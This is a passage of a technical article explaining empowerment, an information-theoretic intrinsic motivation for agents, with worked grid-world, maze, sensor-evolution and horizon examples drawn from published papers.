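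These tests apply to the value of the capacity. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* reports that no general stopping rule can tell a program when its probabilities are within a chosen distance of an optimal distribution. This doesn't affect the scoring of a state, which uses only the value.

### How the cost grows

An agent with k actions and a horizon of n steps has kⁿ possible action sequences, and each round of the algorithm goes through the whole table. The figures below are for an agent with five actions and 100 possible sensor readings.

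| Horizon | Action sequences | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 312,500 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 977 million |
| 15 | 30.5 billion | 3.05 trillion |

At eight bytes an entry, the table for a horizon of ten takes up 7.8 gigabytes, and the table for fifteen about 24 terabytes. Each table covers only one starting state, so computing empowerment for every cell of a 100-cell world would take 100 tables.

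The number of rounds is much less of a problem. By Arimoto's bound, as Fasoulakis and colleagues restate it, the algorithm needs at most about log₂(m)/ε rounds to come within ε bits of the capacity of a channel with m inputs. Here m = kⁿ, so the bound grows only in proportion to the horizon n. The bound is often loose. For the coin-flip example and a tolerance of 0.01 bits, it allows about 160 rounds, but six are enough. Convergence is slow when the sequences have nearly the same effects. Yu tried 100 random tables with two inputs and eight outputs, and the standard algorithm sometimes took hundreds of rounds to meet a very strict tolerance. Enlarging the exponent as far as the theorem allows reduced this to at most 40.

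Faster hardware helps only modestly. Pinto and Ribeiro study a channel that randomly deletes bits from a string. Its inputs are all the strings of a given length, so their number also grows exponentially with length. They report that a plain implementation had reached strings of 17 bits and a more efficient one 28. They reached 31 bits for some versions of the channel by running the sums in parallel on graphics processors and computing probabilities from smaller stored tables instead of storing the full one. Going from 17 bits to 31 multiplies the number of inputs by 16,384, but the same increase would add only six steps to the horizon of an agent with five actions.

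A better way to reduce the computation is to merge action sequences that have the same effect. If two partial sequences lead to the same probabilities for the state of the world, any continuation has the same effect after either, so they can be merged before they are extended. Tracking only the set of reachable states in a noiseless world is a special case. Merging can also help when there is noise. Suppose that each attempted step in the long corridor has a fixed chance of failing. The outcome then depends on how many times the agent tries to go left and right, but not on the order, so its 59,049 ten-step sequences fall into 66 groups. Near a wall the order matters, so the groups are smaller. Where exact merging isn't enough, researchers approximate, for example by keeping only a few representative sequences at long horizons, or by sampling outcomes when the sensor readings are continuous.

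## What does it show in grid worlds with boxes and mazes?

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of two small worlds, a grid with a box on it and a maze. Neither world has noise, so a cell's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce from that cell. Readers can therefore convert each value back into a count and check it by hand.

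### An open grid

The agent lives on an infinite square grid. It has five actions (left, right, forward, back and do nothing), and its sensor reports which cell it is in. In n steps it can get to any cell at most n moves away, and there are 2n² + 2n + 1 of these, so

𝔈 = log₂(2n² + 2n + 1).

That gives 5 reachable cells or 2.32 bits for one step, 13 cells or 3.70 bits for two, and 61 cells or 5.93 bits for five. Without the "do nothing" action, the agent would always finish an odd number of moves from its starting cell after five steps, so it could reach only 36 cells, or 5.17 bits.

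Every cell of an infinite empty grid is like every other, so the empowerment map is flat.

### A box on the grid

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box in one cell and computed five-step empowerment for the cells around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position as well as its own.

| What the sensor reports | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
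| Agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61 outcomes) | 5.93 bits everywhere (61 outcomes) |
| Positions of agent and box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61 outcomes) | 5.93 to 7.79 bits (61 to 221 outcomes) |

**A fixed box** blocks the agent, which stays where it is if it tries to move into the box. An agent right beside the box can reach 58 cells instead of 61. It loses the box's own cell. It also loses the two cells straight behind the box that would otherwise be four and five moves away, because walking round the box takes two extra moves. The paper says that empowerment is lower the closer the agent is to the box, but this is only roughly right. In line with the box, the agent can reach 58 cells from each of the nearest three cells, 59 from the fourth and 60 from the fifth. Anywhere else within reach of the box, even diagonally next to it, the agent loses only the box's cell and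 can reach 60. An agent that starts in the box's own cell can reach all 61, since it can stay there or walk out in any direction.

Sensing a fixed box doesn't change the empowerment map, because the box never moves and so sensing its position can't help distinguish outcomes. The agent's table of probabilities is still different near the box, and Klyubin and colleagues point out that the agent could infer from this that something in the world had changed, even without a sensor for boxes.

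A pushable box that the agent doesn't sense has no effect on the agent's empowerment. The box moves whenever the agent walks into it, so it never changes where the agent ends up.

**A pushable box that the agent does sense** raises empowerment, because an outcome is now a pair of positions, the agent's and the box's. Two walks to the same cell count as different if they leave the box in different places. The highest value belongs to an agent that starts on top of the box. Its first move takes it off the box, and it can then turn round and push. The count from there is as follows:

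| Where the box ends up | Possible agent positions | Number of such box positions | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it started | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| One cell away | 22 | 4 | 88 |
| Two cells away in a straight line | 11 | 4 | 44 |
| Three cells away in a straight line | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Four cells away in a straight line | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| One cell away diagonally | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | | | **221** |

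The base-2 logarithm of 221 is 7.79, as in the paper. By coincidence, an agent on an empty grid has the same number of outcomes after ten steps, so the box adds as many outcomes here as five extra steps would. The agent can never get back on top of the box, because walking into it pushes it. The best cells it can walk to are the four next to the box, which each give it 179 outcomes, or 7.48 bits.

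Salge and colleagues observe that the better sensor lets the agent distinguish states of the world that it could already produce, but doesn't increase the number of states it can produce.

Klyubin and colleagues used the same formula in all four cases, with no term for boxes, yet empowerment is higher near the box if it can move and lower if it can't. This is good evidence that empowerment adapts to the rules of a world without a change to the formula. It is weaker evidence that empowerment picks out what matters, because the researchers chose whether the sensor included the box's position, and that choice turned a flat map into one with a peak. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later used an approximate method to draw similar five-step maps for rooms with a fixed obstacle and with movable boxes. Their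 agent received only image pixels instead of a list of positions.

### A maze

The maze has 10 by 10 cells, with walls between some of them. The agent has the same moves as on the grid, senses its position and stays put if it walks into a wall. Klyubin and colleagues mapped its empowerment at four horizons:

| Horizon | Empowerment, bits | Cells within reach | Cells within reach on an open grid |
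|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 | 61 |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 | about 23 to 85 | 221 |

(The 4.50 must be slightly off, because it falls between the logarithms of 22 and 23.)

At one step, empowerment depends only on how many walls touch the cell. A dead end has 1 bit because the agent can only stay or go back. Salge and colleagues remark that an agent locked in a room whose walls are one step away would score as high as an agent on an open field. At longer horizons, empowerment depends more on the layout of the maze. In ten steps, the agent can reach 85 of the 100 cells from the best cell and about 23 from the worst.

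The researchers computed each cell's average distance, which is the average number of moves on the shortest path from that cell to every other. An agent that might have to go anywhere in the maze would do best to wait in the cell where this average is lowest. When they plotted ten-step empowerment against average distance, cells with high empowerment tended to have low average distances, and they call the two "roughly anti-correlated". They give no correlation coefficient, and the plot covers a single maze.

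### Adding a predator

Klyubin and colleagues didn't expect this relation to hold in a world with a predator. A predator doesn't move the walls, so the average distances stay the same and are a poor guide to where the agent is safe. Empowerment can take the predator into account if we assume that all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect, which makes its empowerment 0.

Empowerment also drops before the agent dies. Suppose that, on the open grid, a predator is close enough to catch the agent on every five-step walk to 30 of the 61 cells it could otherwise reach. Those walks all end in the same sensor reading, "dead", which leaves 31 living outcomes and one dead one, so empowerment falls from 5.93 bits to log₂ 32, or 5 bits. If the predator can catch the agent whatever it does, the agent's empowerment is 0 while it is still alive.

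Empowerment includes no special penalty for death. Death counts as one outcome among others, and it lowers empowerment only because it replaces many possible outcomes with one. An agent that can only stay where it is has 0 bits of empowerment, and it would have 1 bit if it could also jump off a cliff.

The 2005 paper describes the predator but does not simulate it. In one of Mohamed and Rezende's test worlds, a predator chases the agent, which receives no external reward. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), the agent tries not to get caught because it would lose control over later states if it died.

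### When does a local count track a global distance?

Five-step empowerment depends only on what lies within five steps, whereas the average distance depends on the whole maze, so it would be useful if empowerment could substitute for average distance.

In a noiseless world where the agent can also stand still, the two quantities have an exact relation. Let N be the number of cells in the world and N(t) the number within t steps of the starting cell, so that t-step empowerment is log₂ N(t). A cell at distance d is missing from the reachable set at horizons 0, 1, ..., d−1, which is d times in all. Counting the missing cells at every horizon therefore gives the total distance:

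sum of distances to all cells = Σ (N − N(t)), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, ...

*In-Core Computation of Geometric Centralities with HyperBall* (2013) computes distances in very large networks with an equivalent sum over the number of nodes at each exact distance. The empowerment values at all horizons together therefore determine the average distance. Empowerment at a single horizon gives only one term of the sum, so a cell with higher empowerment at that horizon can still have a greater average distance to other cells.

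For example, a grid world could have two 5-by-5 rooms joined by a corridor five cells long and one cell wide that opens into the middle of the facing walls.

| Starting cell | Average distance | 2-step empowerment | 5-step empowerment | 6-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the corridor | 5.85 moves | 2.32 bits (5 cells) | 4.52 bits (23 cells) | 5.04 bits (33 cells) |
| Middle of a room | 6.76 moves | 3.70 bits (13 cells) | 4.81 bits (28 cells) | 4.86 bits (29 cells) |

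The corridor is closer to everything on average, but an agent has more options in the room when it can take up to five steps. With six steps, it has more options in the corridor because it can reach enough of both rooms from there.

At a horizon of one, empowerment depends only on the number of neighbours, which network scientists call a node's degree. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) explains that degree can mislead because two nodes with one neighbour each may be at very different distances from the rest of the network, for example if one of them is attached to a well-connected hub. *A Faster Method to Estimate Closeness Centrality Ranking* (2017) found no general correlation between degree and closeness, although the node with the highest degree also ranked at or near the top for closeness.

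Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, tested the relation at longer horizons. They treated each state of a world as a node in a graph, with links for the actions that lead from one state to another. They compared n-step empowerment with closeness centrality, the inverse of a node's average distance to all the others.

Their first graph came from the world with the pushable box. They started the agent on top of the box, followed every sequence of 30 actions and reached 419,121 states. For the states with the box in its original place, they plotted closeness against three-, five- and seven-step empowerment. When the box was within reach, closeness and empowerment rose together. When it was out of reach, empowerment was constant but closeness still varied.

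Part of the agreement near the box comes from how Anthony and colleagues built the graph. An infinite grid has no finite average distance, so they used only the states within 30 actions of the agent standing on the box. This makes the starting state central by construction. In an empty infinite grid, the same method would also make the starting cell the most central, although its empowerment is the same as every other cell's. They did check that graphs of 20, 25 and 30 steps give nearly proportional closeness values, but all of these had the same centre, so the check doesn't remove the problem.

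The other graph avoids this difficulty because it was finite from the start. Anthony and colleagues grew it to 400,000 nodes by linking each new node to three existing ones, favoring those that already had many links. This produces a few hubs and many nodes with few links, as in many real networks. Even two-step empowerment matched closeness well among the most central nodes, and three-step empowerment matched it better. At longer horizons the agreement among the top nodes got worse, because nearly all nodes were within reach of the central ones, whose scores were therefore all close to the maximum.

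These results support only the claim that, in a world built on the same plan throughout, the agent's neighbourhood gives some information about the whole. This doesn't hold in every world. Suppose that one infinite grid has a pushable box 20 cells east of the agent and another has no box. The agent's five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits in both, because it can't reach the box in five steps. Salge and colleagues suggest that the relation between empowerment and global measures may need a certain uniformity in the world, and that "pockets" with different local rules would limit it. They knew of no characterisation, even a partial one, of the worlds in which the relation holds.

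### What *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves

Ji and colleagues set out to provide a formal link between empowerment and centrality in October 2026. Their theorems concern a version of empowerment that differs from the one in the box and maze experiments:

- The agent observes the complete state of the world, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call such a world a fully observed Markov decision process.
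- The agent doesn't fix a sequence of actions in advance. It chooses a "skill", which is a rule for picking actions that can respond to what happens on the way, and the skill is the input of the channel.
- The final reading comes at a random time. After t steps, the probability that the process stops there is (1−γ)γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The average is 1 step for γ = 0.5 and 19 steps for γ = 0.95.
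- The skills must satisfy a technical condition (measurability), which matters only when states or skills are continuous.

Let P(s₀) be the set of all probability distributions over final states that the agent can bring about from the state s₀. The main theorem is

𝔈(s₀) = min over q of [max over p in P(s₀) of D(p‖q)],

where D is relative entropy and q can be any distribution over states. One looks for the q whose greatest divergence from anything in P(s₀) is as small as possible. Empowerment is that divergence, so it works like the radius of the smallest ball that contains everything the agent can do. The best q is the average outcome under the capacity-achieving choice of skills, and every skill in use lies exactly on the surface of the ball. Action sequences meet the same condition at the maximum that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds, and the formula also holds for ordinary n-step empowerment.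 On the open grid, the best q gives each of the 61 cells a probability of 1/61, and any sequence ending in a single cell has a divergence of log₂ 61 from it.

Ji and colleagues conclude that highly empowered states are central states, and their theorem supports this in a particular sense of "central". The ball lies in a space of probability distributions, so its centre is a distribution rather than a place, and its radius measures how varied the agent's possible futures are. Every state has such a ball, including a cell in the corner of a maze. Because the theorem has no term for distance to the rest of the world, a state in a remote pocket with many options would count as central. They acknowledge that the right geometry is relative entropy between distributions rather than physical distance. The paper therefore doesn't settle the question Salge and colleagues left open, of when empowerment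 at a short horizon agrees with closeness centrality.

A second result, for worlds with finitely many states, relates empowerment more closely to distance. Suppose the agent repeatedly starts from s₀, runs a skill until the random stopping time, and counts the attempts it needs to finish in a particular target state. The expected number is 1/p(target) if it draws a new skill at random each time, and 1/p(target|z) if it always uses skill z. The average logarithm of the first number divided by the second is the mutual information, so empowerment is the largest average reduction in attempts, on a logarithmic scale, from committing to a skill. With four skills that reliably lead to four different places, a random choice takes four attempts on average and the right skill takes one, which gives 2 bits.

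This measures how many attempts, not moves, the agent saves by choosing, whereas closeness centrality is about how long the agent needs. In an appendix, Ji and colleagues obtain a saving in a quantity closer to travel time, but for a modified empowerment in which the agent keeps drawing new skills along one continuous path.

Small experiments by Ji and colleagues fit the two-room example. On an 8 by 8 grid with a dividing wall and a single opening, they computed empowerment with a short time scale (γ = 0.5) and a long one (γ = 0.95). With the opening in the middle of the wall, empowerment was high there even at the short time scale. With the opening in a corner, empowerment was highest in the middle of each half at the short time scale and at the opening at the long one. On a 5 by 5 grid, an agent needed a key to enter part of the space. An agent trained to seek high empowerment fetched the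 key first and then went to the central cell. Empowerment in that cell was lower without the key, a difference that a map of physical distances alone would not show. All these values are lower bounds, because the researchers searched only a random sample of skills.

Ji and colleagues also examine whether an empowered state is a good place to wait for an unknown task. Suppose a world has finitely many states, each state gets an independent random reward with an average of zero, and the agent then picks its best skill. Its expected reward is at least about 0.34 times the mutual information, in bits, between its skills and the final state. The variance of the rewards in this theorem grows with the number of states.

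The guarantee is only a lower bound, so a state with more empowerment may still be worse. In the paper's example, one starting state gives a choice between two end states, each of which the agent reaches with certainty, for 1 bit of empowerment. Another gives a choice of three, but the agent reaches its target only 23 times in 30 and otherwise lands on one of the other two, for 0.57 bits. With rewards scaled to the number of end states, the three-option start has the higher expected reward, 0.95 against 0.80. If the rewards instead have a variance of 1 in both cases, the two-option start is slightly ahead, 0.564 to 0.550. Raising the hit rate to 80% puts the three-option start ahead again, at 0.592, though its empowerment is still only 0.66 bits.

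The lower bound weakens if some rewards are more likely than others, and it can fall to zero if the rewards vary only in ways that the agent's skills don't affect. It also doesn't hold in continuous spaces with smooth rewards, where a tiny region can contain any number of distinguishable end states. Empowerment can then be arbitrarily large even though the reward is almost the same at all of those states.

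## How do sensors, actuators and the length of look-ahead change it?

The box on the grid raised empowerment only for an agent that could both push it and sense where it was. An agent can therefore gain empowerment by getting a better body as well as by moving to a better place. Klyubin and colleagues tested the effect of a better body in *Empowerment*, their other 2005 paper, by letting an evolutionary algorithm design first the agent's sensor and then its actuator. The length of look-ahead, which the designer also chooses, matters just as much.

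### Evolving a sensor

The agent lives on an infinite square grid with a signal source in one cell. The signal has strength 1/d² at distance d from the source and strength 2 in the source's own cell. At each step the agent stays where it is or moves to one of the four neighbouring cells. Its sensor consists of sampling points at fixed positions relative to its body, like feelers of different lengths. The sensor reading is the sampling point where the signal is strongest, with ties broken at random.

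An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best candidates of each generation and makes altered copies of them. Here each candidate was a layout of up to 20 sampling points, all within 10 cells of the agent horizontally and vertically. Each search started with five random layouts. In each generation, the algorithm made five copies of each layout, added or deleted a few points in each copy, and kept the best five of the originals and copies combined. The researchers ran at least ten searches of 1,000 generations each and kept the best layouts.

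The fitness of a layout was the agent's four-step empowerment from a given starting cell, minus 0.001 bits for every sampling point. This penalty is small compared with the 0.074 bits gained by going from 19 distinguishable readings to 20, but it removes points that add nothing. Without a penalty, a useless sensor would not lower fitness. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent with eyes in a place with no light, where a penalty on sensors would favour losing the eyes. If the agent could also produce a flash that its eyes can see, empowerment would favour keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

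The best scores, from six starting cells, are in the second column below. The third column belongs to the actuator experiment.

| Starting cell (source at 0, 0) | Evolved sensor, bits | Evolved actuator, bits |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 | 4.000 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | 2.807 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | 2.807 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | 2.807 |

A sensor with 20 possible readings limits empowerment to log₂ 20, or 4.322 bits, and the agent reaches this maximum at the source. It can get to 41 cells in four steps, so the sensor is the limiting factor. The evolved sensor layout is a cluster of points around the agent. When the agent ends up three cells east of the source, the point three cells to its west lies on the source and gives the strongest signal. Each point corresponds to one position of the agent, so the sensor measures the agent's position.

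This only works while the source is within reach of the sampling points. From (10, 0), 25 of the 41 possible end cells leave the source within 10 cells of the agent in both directions, which is still enough for 20 readings. From (10, 10) only 15 do, and the evolved sensor scores 3.907 bits, which is log₂ 15. This also explains why repeated searches at (10, 10) kept returning almost the same layout, while those at (0, 0) and (10, 0) returned different layouts with identical scores. At (10, 10) the sensor has to use all 15 cells, whereas it can choose its 20 from 41 at (0, 0) and from 25 at (10, 0).

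At greater distances from the source, no point can ever lie on it. The strongest signal is then at the nearest point, and which point that is depends mainly on the direction of the source. The evolved layouts at 20 cells are arcs, roughly centred on the source, which measure its bearing. They do less well, partly because four steps hardly change the bearing of a distant source. Ties for the strongest signal also lower the capacity by adding noise. The capacity is 3.248 bits, and only a noisy channel can have a capacity that is not the logarithm of a whole number.

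In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues repeated the search with the agent at every distance from 1 to 20 cells east of the source. The best sensor was a cluster at distances up to 11 and an arc from 12 onwards. Arcs were already in the population at shorter distances but scored lower. They compare this switch to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water, in which a gradual change in conditions produces an abrupt change of form. They suggest that a principle like empowerment might help explain the variety of sense organs in nature.

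The fitness function has no term for position or bearing, so the switch results from the calculation. However, the distance at which it occurs depends on the researchers' limit on how far away the sampling points can lie. Under that limit, the number of end cells from which a sampling point can lie on the source falls from 25 at a distance of 10 to 16 at 11, 9 at 12 and 4 at 13. If the points could lie up to 20 cells away, a cluster would still reach 4.322 bits at a distance of 20, and an arc could not beat it there.

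### Evolving an actuator

In the second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues gave the agent a fixed sensor whose 16 readings showed the rough direction of the source. The algorithm now chose up to ten actions for the agent, each a jump of up to four cells horizontally and four vertically. The rest of the set-up stayed the same.

With 16 readings the ceiling is 4 bits, and the agent reached it with four actions from all three starting cells nearer the source. From the three cells further away it got 2.807 bits, or log₂ 7, which is what seven reliably distinguishable readings would give. The agent can't get round to the other side of the source from there, because four jumps cover at most 16 cells in any direction and the source is 20 away. Extra actions would not have helped, so the cost term cut the set to two or three. With longer jumps, the agent reached 4 bits from all six starting cells,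 again with only four actions, so its limited reach had caused the shortfall.

Repeated runs produced many different sets of actions with exactly the same score, and these varied much more than the sensors did. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues attribute this to the agent's freedom to choose its own actions, which lets it make up for an odd set of jumps by combining them differently. The agent can't choose how the signal is distributed in the world, so its sensor has to fit that distribution. They expect the difference to shrink in real animals, whose limbs use energy and can move only in certain ways. They predict that evolution for empowerment will shape actuators less specifically than sensors when such constraints are absent.

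The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. An actuator could use any four of 81 possible jumps, including staying put, which gives about 1.66 million combinations. The order of the jumps doesn't affect where the agent lands on an open grid, so four actions over four steps can lead to as many as 35 cells, more than twice the number of readings they had to produce. The evolved sensors also varied more between runs near the source, where they had similar slack, than elsewhere. A fairer test would constrain sensors and actuators equally tightly.

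Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer can also direct an agent's behaviour by computing empowerment from only part of what it senses. If only the agent's location counts, for example, the agent should concentrate on being able to move around and will have no reason to prefer cells next to a pushable box.

### How far ahead to look

Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of the model. In their example, a predator chasing its prey uses up time and energy, which lowers its empowerment over a short horizon, but eating the prey prolongs its life, which raises its empowerment over a long horizon.

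A corridor of eight cells shows how the horizon affects empowerment across a whole map. The agent can go left, go right or stay, a step into an end wall leaves it in place, and its sensor reports its cell. Without noise, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach within the horizon. The corridor is symmetric, so the table gives only cells 1 to 4.

| Horizon | Cell 1 (end) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Highest minus lowest |
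|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 2 | 2.322 | 2.322 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.322 | 2.585 | 2.807 | 0.807 |
| 4 | 2.322 | 2.585 | 2.807 | 3 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 2.585 | 2.807 | 3 | 3 | 0.415 |
| 6 | 2.807 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.193 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With a look-ahead of one step, empowerment differs only between the end cells and the rest. At three steps, it rises all the way from the ends to the middle, and the differences between cells are largest. After that, the cells near the middle reach the limit of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the others catch up. At seven steps the agent can get from any cell to any other, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere and the agent can't use it to decide where to go.

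In any finite, noiseless world where the agent can stand still and can get from every state to every other, all states have the same empowerment once the horizon is at least as long as the shortest route between any two states. That empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of 100 steps, every cell of the 100-cell maze would have an empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), Schneider, Krug and colleagues mapped empowerment in a small grid world with a "wait" action at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step map was mostly uniform.

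An agent that can do and perceive everything finds no structure in its world. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", comparing the agent to the gods of the Trojan War, who had to act through figures of limited knowledge and power to take any meaningful part in the war.

A sensor that records too much can flatten the empowerment map, just as too much power to act can. If the sensor also records every past action, every cell of the corridor has the maximum empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, per step. This sensor flattens the map at every horizon, whereas lengthening the horizon flattens it gradually.

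The number of action sequences or the number of sensor readings, whichever is smaller, limits the capacity. If one number is far larger than the other, every state may reach that limit, and empowerment would then not distinguish between them. Some states may still fall short of it. If a wall sealed off cell 1 of the corridor, for example, its empowerment would be 0 at any horizon. Salge and colleagues regard the choice of suitable limits on acting and sensing as an open research question.

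Between the extremes, the horizon also changes which places come out on top, as in the two-room worlds of Ji and colleagues. Schneider and colleagues propose to avoid choosing a single horizon by adding up the empowerment values for many. Their "discounted empowerment" is

𝔈(1 step) + λ 𝔈(2 steps) + λ² 𝔈(3 steps) + ...,

where λ is a number above 0 and at most 1, and the sum runs up to the length of an episode. With λ = 0.5, the first seven horizons of the corridor add up to 2.88 bits for an end cell and 4.15 for cell 4. All longer horizons add the same amount to every cell, so the map never goes flat. With λ = 1 the measure comes close to average distance, which likewise depends on the number of cells within reach at every horizon.

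Schneider and colleagues say that this removes the need to find the right horizon for each environment. But someone still has to choose λ, and a small λ makes the measure nearly as short-sighted as one-step empowerment. The measure also requires the values for long horizons, which take the most computation.

### When a longer horizon lowers empowerment

In the corridor, no cell's empowerment falls as the horizon grows. The same is true in every noiseless world with a "stay" action that leaves the whole world's state unchanged. If a sequence of n actions leads to a certain reading, adding "stay" at the end gives the same reading after n + 1 actions. The set of possible readings therefore never shrinks, and neither does empowerment, which without noise is the logarithm of the set's size. This argument does not carry over to noisy worlds, because an agent that chooses "stay" may still move.

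The argument also fails if the world changes while the agent waits. For example, an agent might be on a raft in a wide river, three cells above a waterfall. At every step the current carries the raft one cell downstream, and the agent can steer one cell left, one cell right or straight on. Once the raft has gone over, the agent always gets the same sensor reading, whatever it does.

| Horizon | Possible readings | Empowerment, bits |
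|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.585 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.322 |
| 3 | 1 (over the waterfall) | 0 |

The waterfall is an absorbing state, meaning one the agent can never leave. Empowerment drops to zero because the agent can't avoid this state, not merely because it exists. If the agent could hold the raft in place, the waterfall would be one more possible outcome, like the cliff edge that gave a trapped agent an extra bit.

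Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent pushes the cart left or right ten times and then senses the pole's angle. If the pole starts out leaning further than a critical angle, the agent's ten-step empowerment is zero, because the pole will have fallen onto the cart whatever the agent does. With a shorter horizon, the agent would sense the pole before it landed, when the pushes could still affect the angle.

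With a horizon of two steps, the raft's empowerment is 2.322 bits both just above the waterfall and far upstream. The horizon therefore needs to be long enough to include whatever the agent should avoid, but short enough that empowerment still differs between places. In a large world, there may be too many action sequences to compute empowerment exactly at such a horizon.

### Keeping only the most useful sequences

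The simplest way to reduce the computation is to sample a fixed number of action sequences at random. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the computation then grows only in proportion to the horizon, but that the estimate gets worse because a longer horizon usually has more possible outcomes. With 1,000 sampled sequences, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. On an open grid with a "do nothing" action, an agent can reach 1,861 cells in 30 steps, which gives an empowerment of 10.86 bits. The estimates then cluster below the limit set by the number of samples, and the map flattens again.

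Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Impoverished Empowerment* (2011), chose the sequences more carefully. They wanted a method that an organism might conceivably use, and they thought it unlikely that any organism searches through every possible course of action. Their agent has a working memory, in which it can examine all short sequences, and a limited long-term memory for the ones it keeps. The method works in rounds:

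1. List all sequences of n actions, where n is usually below 6, and compute their empowerment in the ordinary way.
2. Sort the sequences into a small number of groups, so that knowing the group tells as much as possible about the final state. The researchers used the information bottleneck for this, a standard technique for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another.
3. From each group, keep the one sequence that belongs to it most clearly.
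4. Extend every sequence in memory by another n actions and go back to step 2.

The test world was a grid with walls, where the agent could move in four directions but had no "stay" action. With three steps there were 64 sequences and 16 possible end cells. An agent with room for 16 sequences kept one for each end cell, so it lost no empowerment. With room for only 12, it dropped the four end cells that the most sequences led to. On open ground these are the cells next to the start, each reached by nine of the 64 sequences. With six steps and room for four of the 4,096 sequences, it kept only end cells that a single sequence could reach.

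Anthony and colleagues see this preference for hard-to-reach states as a first step towards longer look-ahead. The preference must come from the way the method forms its groups, not from empowerment itself, since in a noiseless world any 12 different end cells give the same empowerment of log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits.

For the same reason, the distance between end cells doesn't matter when there is no noise. Two neighbouring cells are as distinct as two cells in different rooms, so in a world with four rooms the agent's four sequences did not always lead to one room each. The researchers then replaced each action with a random one 5% of the time. This made neighbouring end cells easy to confuse, and the selected sequences led to places further apart. Several included a push against a wall on the way through a doorway. The researchers interpreted this seemingly wasted step as a strategy for a world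 where random moves can take the agent off course.

The main gain was a longer look-ahead. To look 15 steps ahead, the agent worked in three rounds of five steps, keeping 16 sequences after each. In the first round it examined 4⁵, or 1,024, sequences. In the second and third it extended each of the 16 kept sequences in 1,024 ways, for a total of 33,792 sequences over the three rounds. An exhaustive search would need 1.07 billion. The end points included the four furthest cells straight north, south, east and west, and more than half of eight other corner points.

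Shortening the search in this way is harmless as long as the agent drops only duplicates. Once memory is too small to keep one sequence per end cell, the agent misses anything it can reach only through a discarded cell, such as a passage that begins just past it. Anthony and colleagues report that the method also worked with doors and bridges in early trials, but they give no results for these.

They also acknowledge that the method no longer measures how desirable a state is. On open ground, an agent without a "stay" action can reach 256 cells in 15 steps, which gives 8 bits, but 16 sequences can carry at most 4 bits. Almost any place with 16 distinct outcomes would get the same score, so the interesting result is the list of sequences. *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, a later paper by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, combines the two aims again in "soft-horizon empowerment".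 This method groups action sequences into strategies according to how much the states that could follow them overlap, and keeps a set of sequences that should maintain the agent's expected future options. The paper tests it on a box-pushing puzzle and a predator game modelled on *Pac-Man*.

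## What difference does it make what the agent knows when it acts?

In the box, maze and corridor examples, the starting state is known and the agent chooses all its actions in advance. Real agents often have only a rough idea of their situation when they begin, and they learn more as they act.

Suppose a room has a light and two buttons. In half of all rooms, the left button turns the light on and the right button turns it off. In the other half, the buttons work the other way round. The agent presses one button and then senses whether the light is on.

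| Kind of room | Probability of light after pressing left | Probability of light after pressing right | Capacity, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all rooms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that knows which kind of room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment in either kind. For an agent that doesn't know, only the bottom row applies. The light comes on half the time whichever button it presses, so its empowerment is 0, even though the buttons work perfectly in every room.

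### Context-free, contextual and state-dependent empowerment

State-dependent empowerment is the capacity of the channel that holds in one state r of the world:

𝔈(r) = max I(A;S|R = r), over all distributions p(a),

where A stands for the whole action sequence and S for the final reading. Its average over states is 𝔈(R) = Σ p(r) 𝔈(r).

Context-free empowerment, 𝔈(free), is the capacity of the averaged channel p(s|a) = Σ p(r) p(s|a, r). State-dependent empowerment reverses the order, finding the capacity of the channel for each r first and then averaging the capacities.

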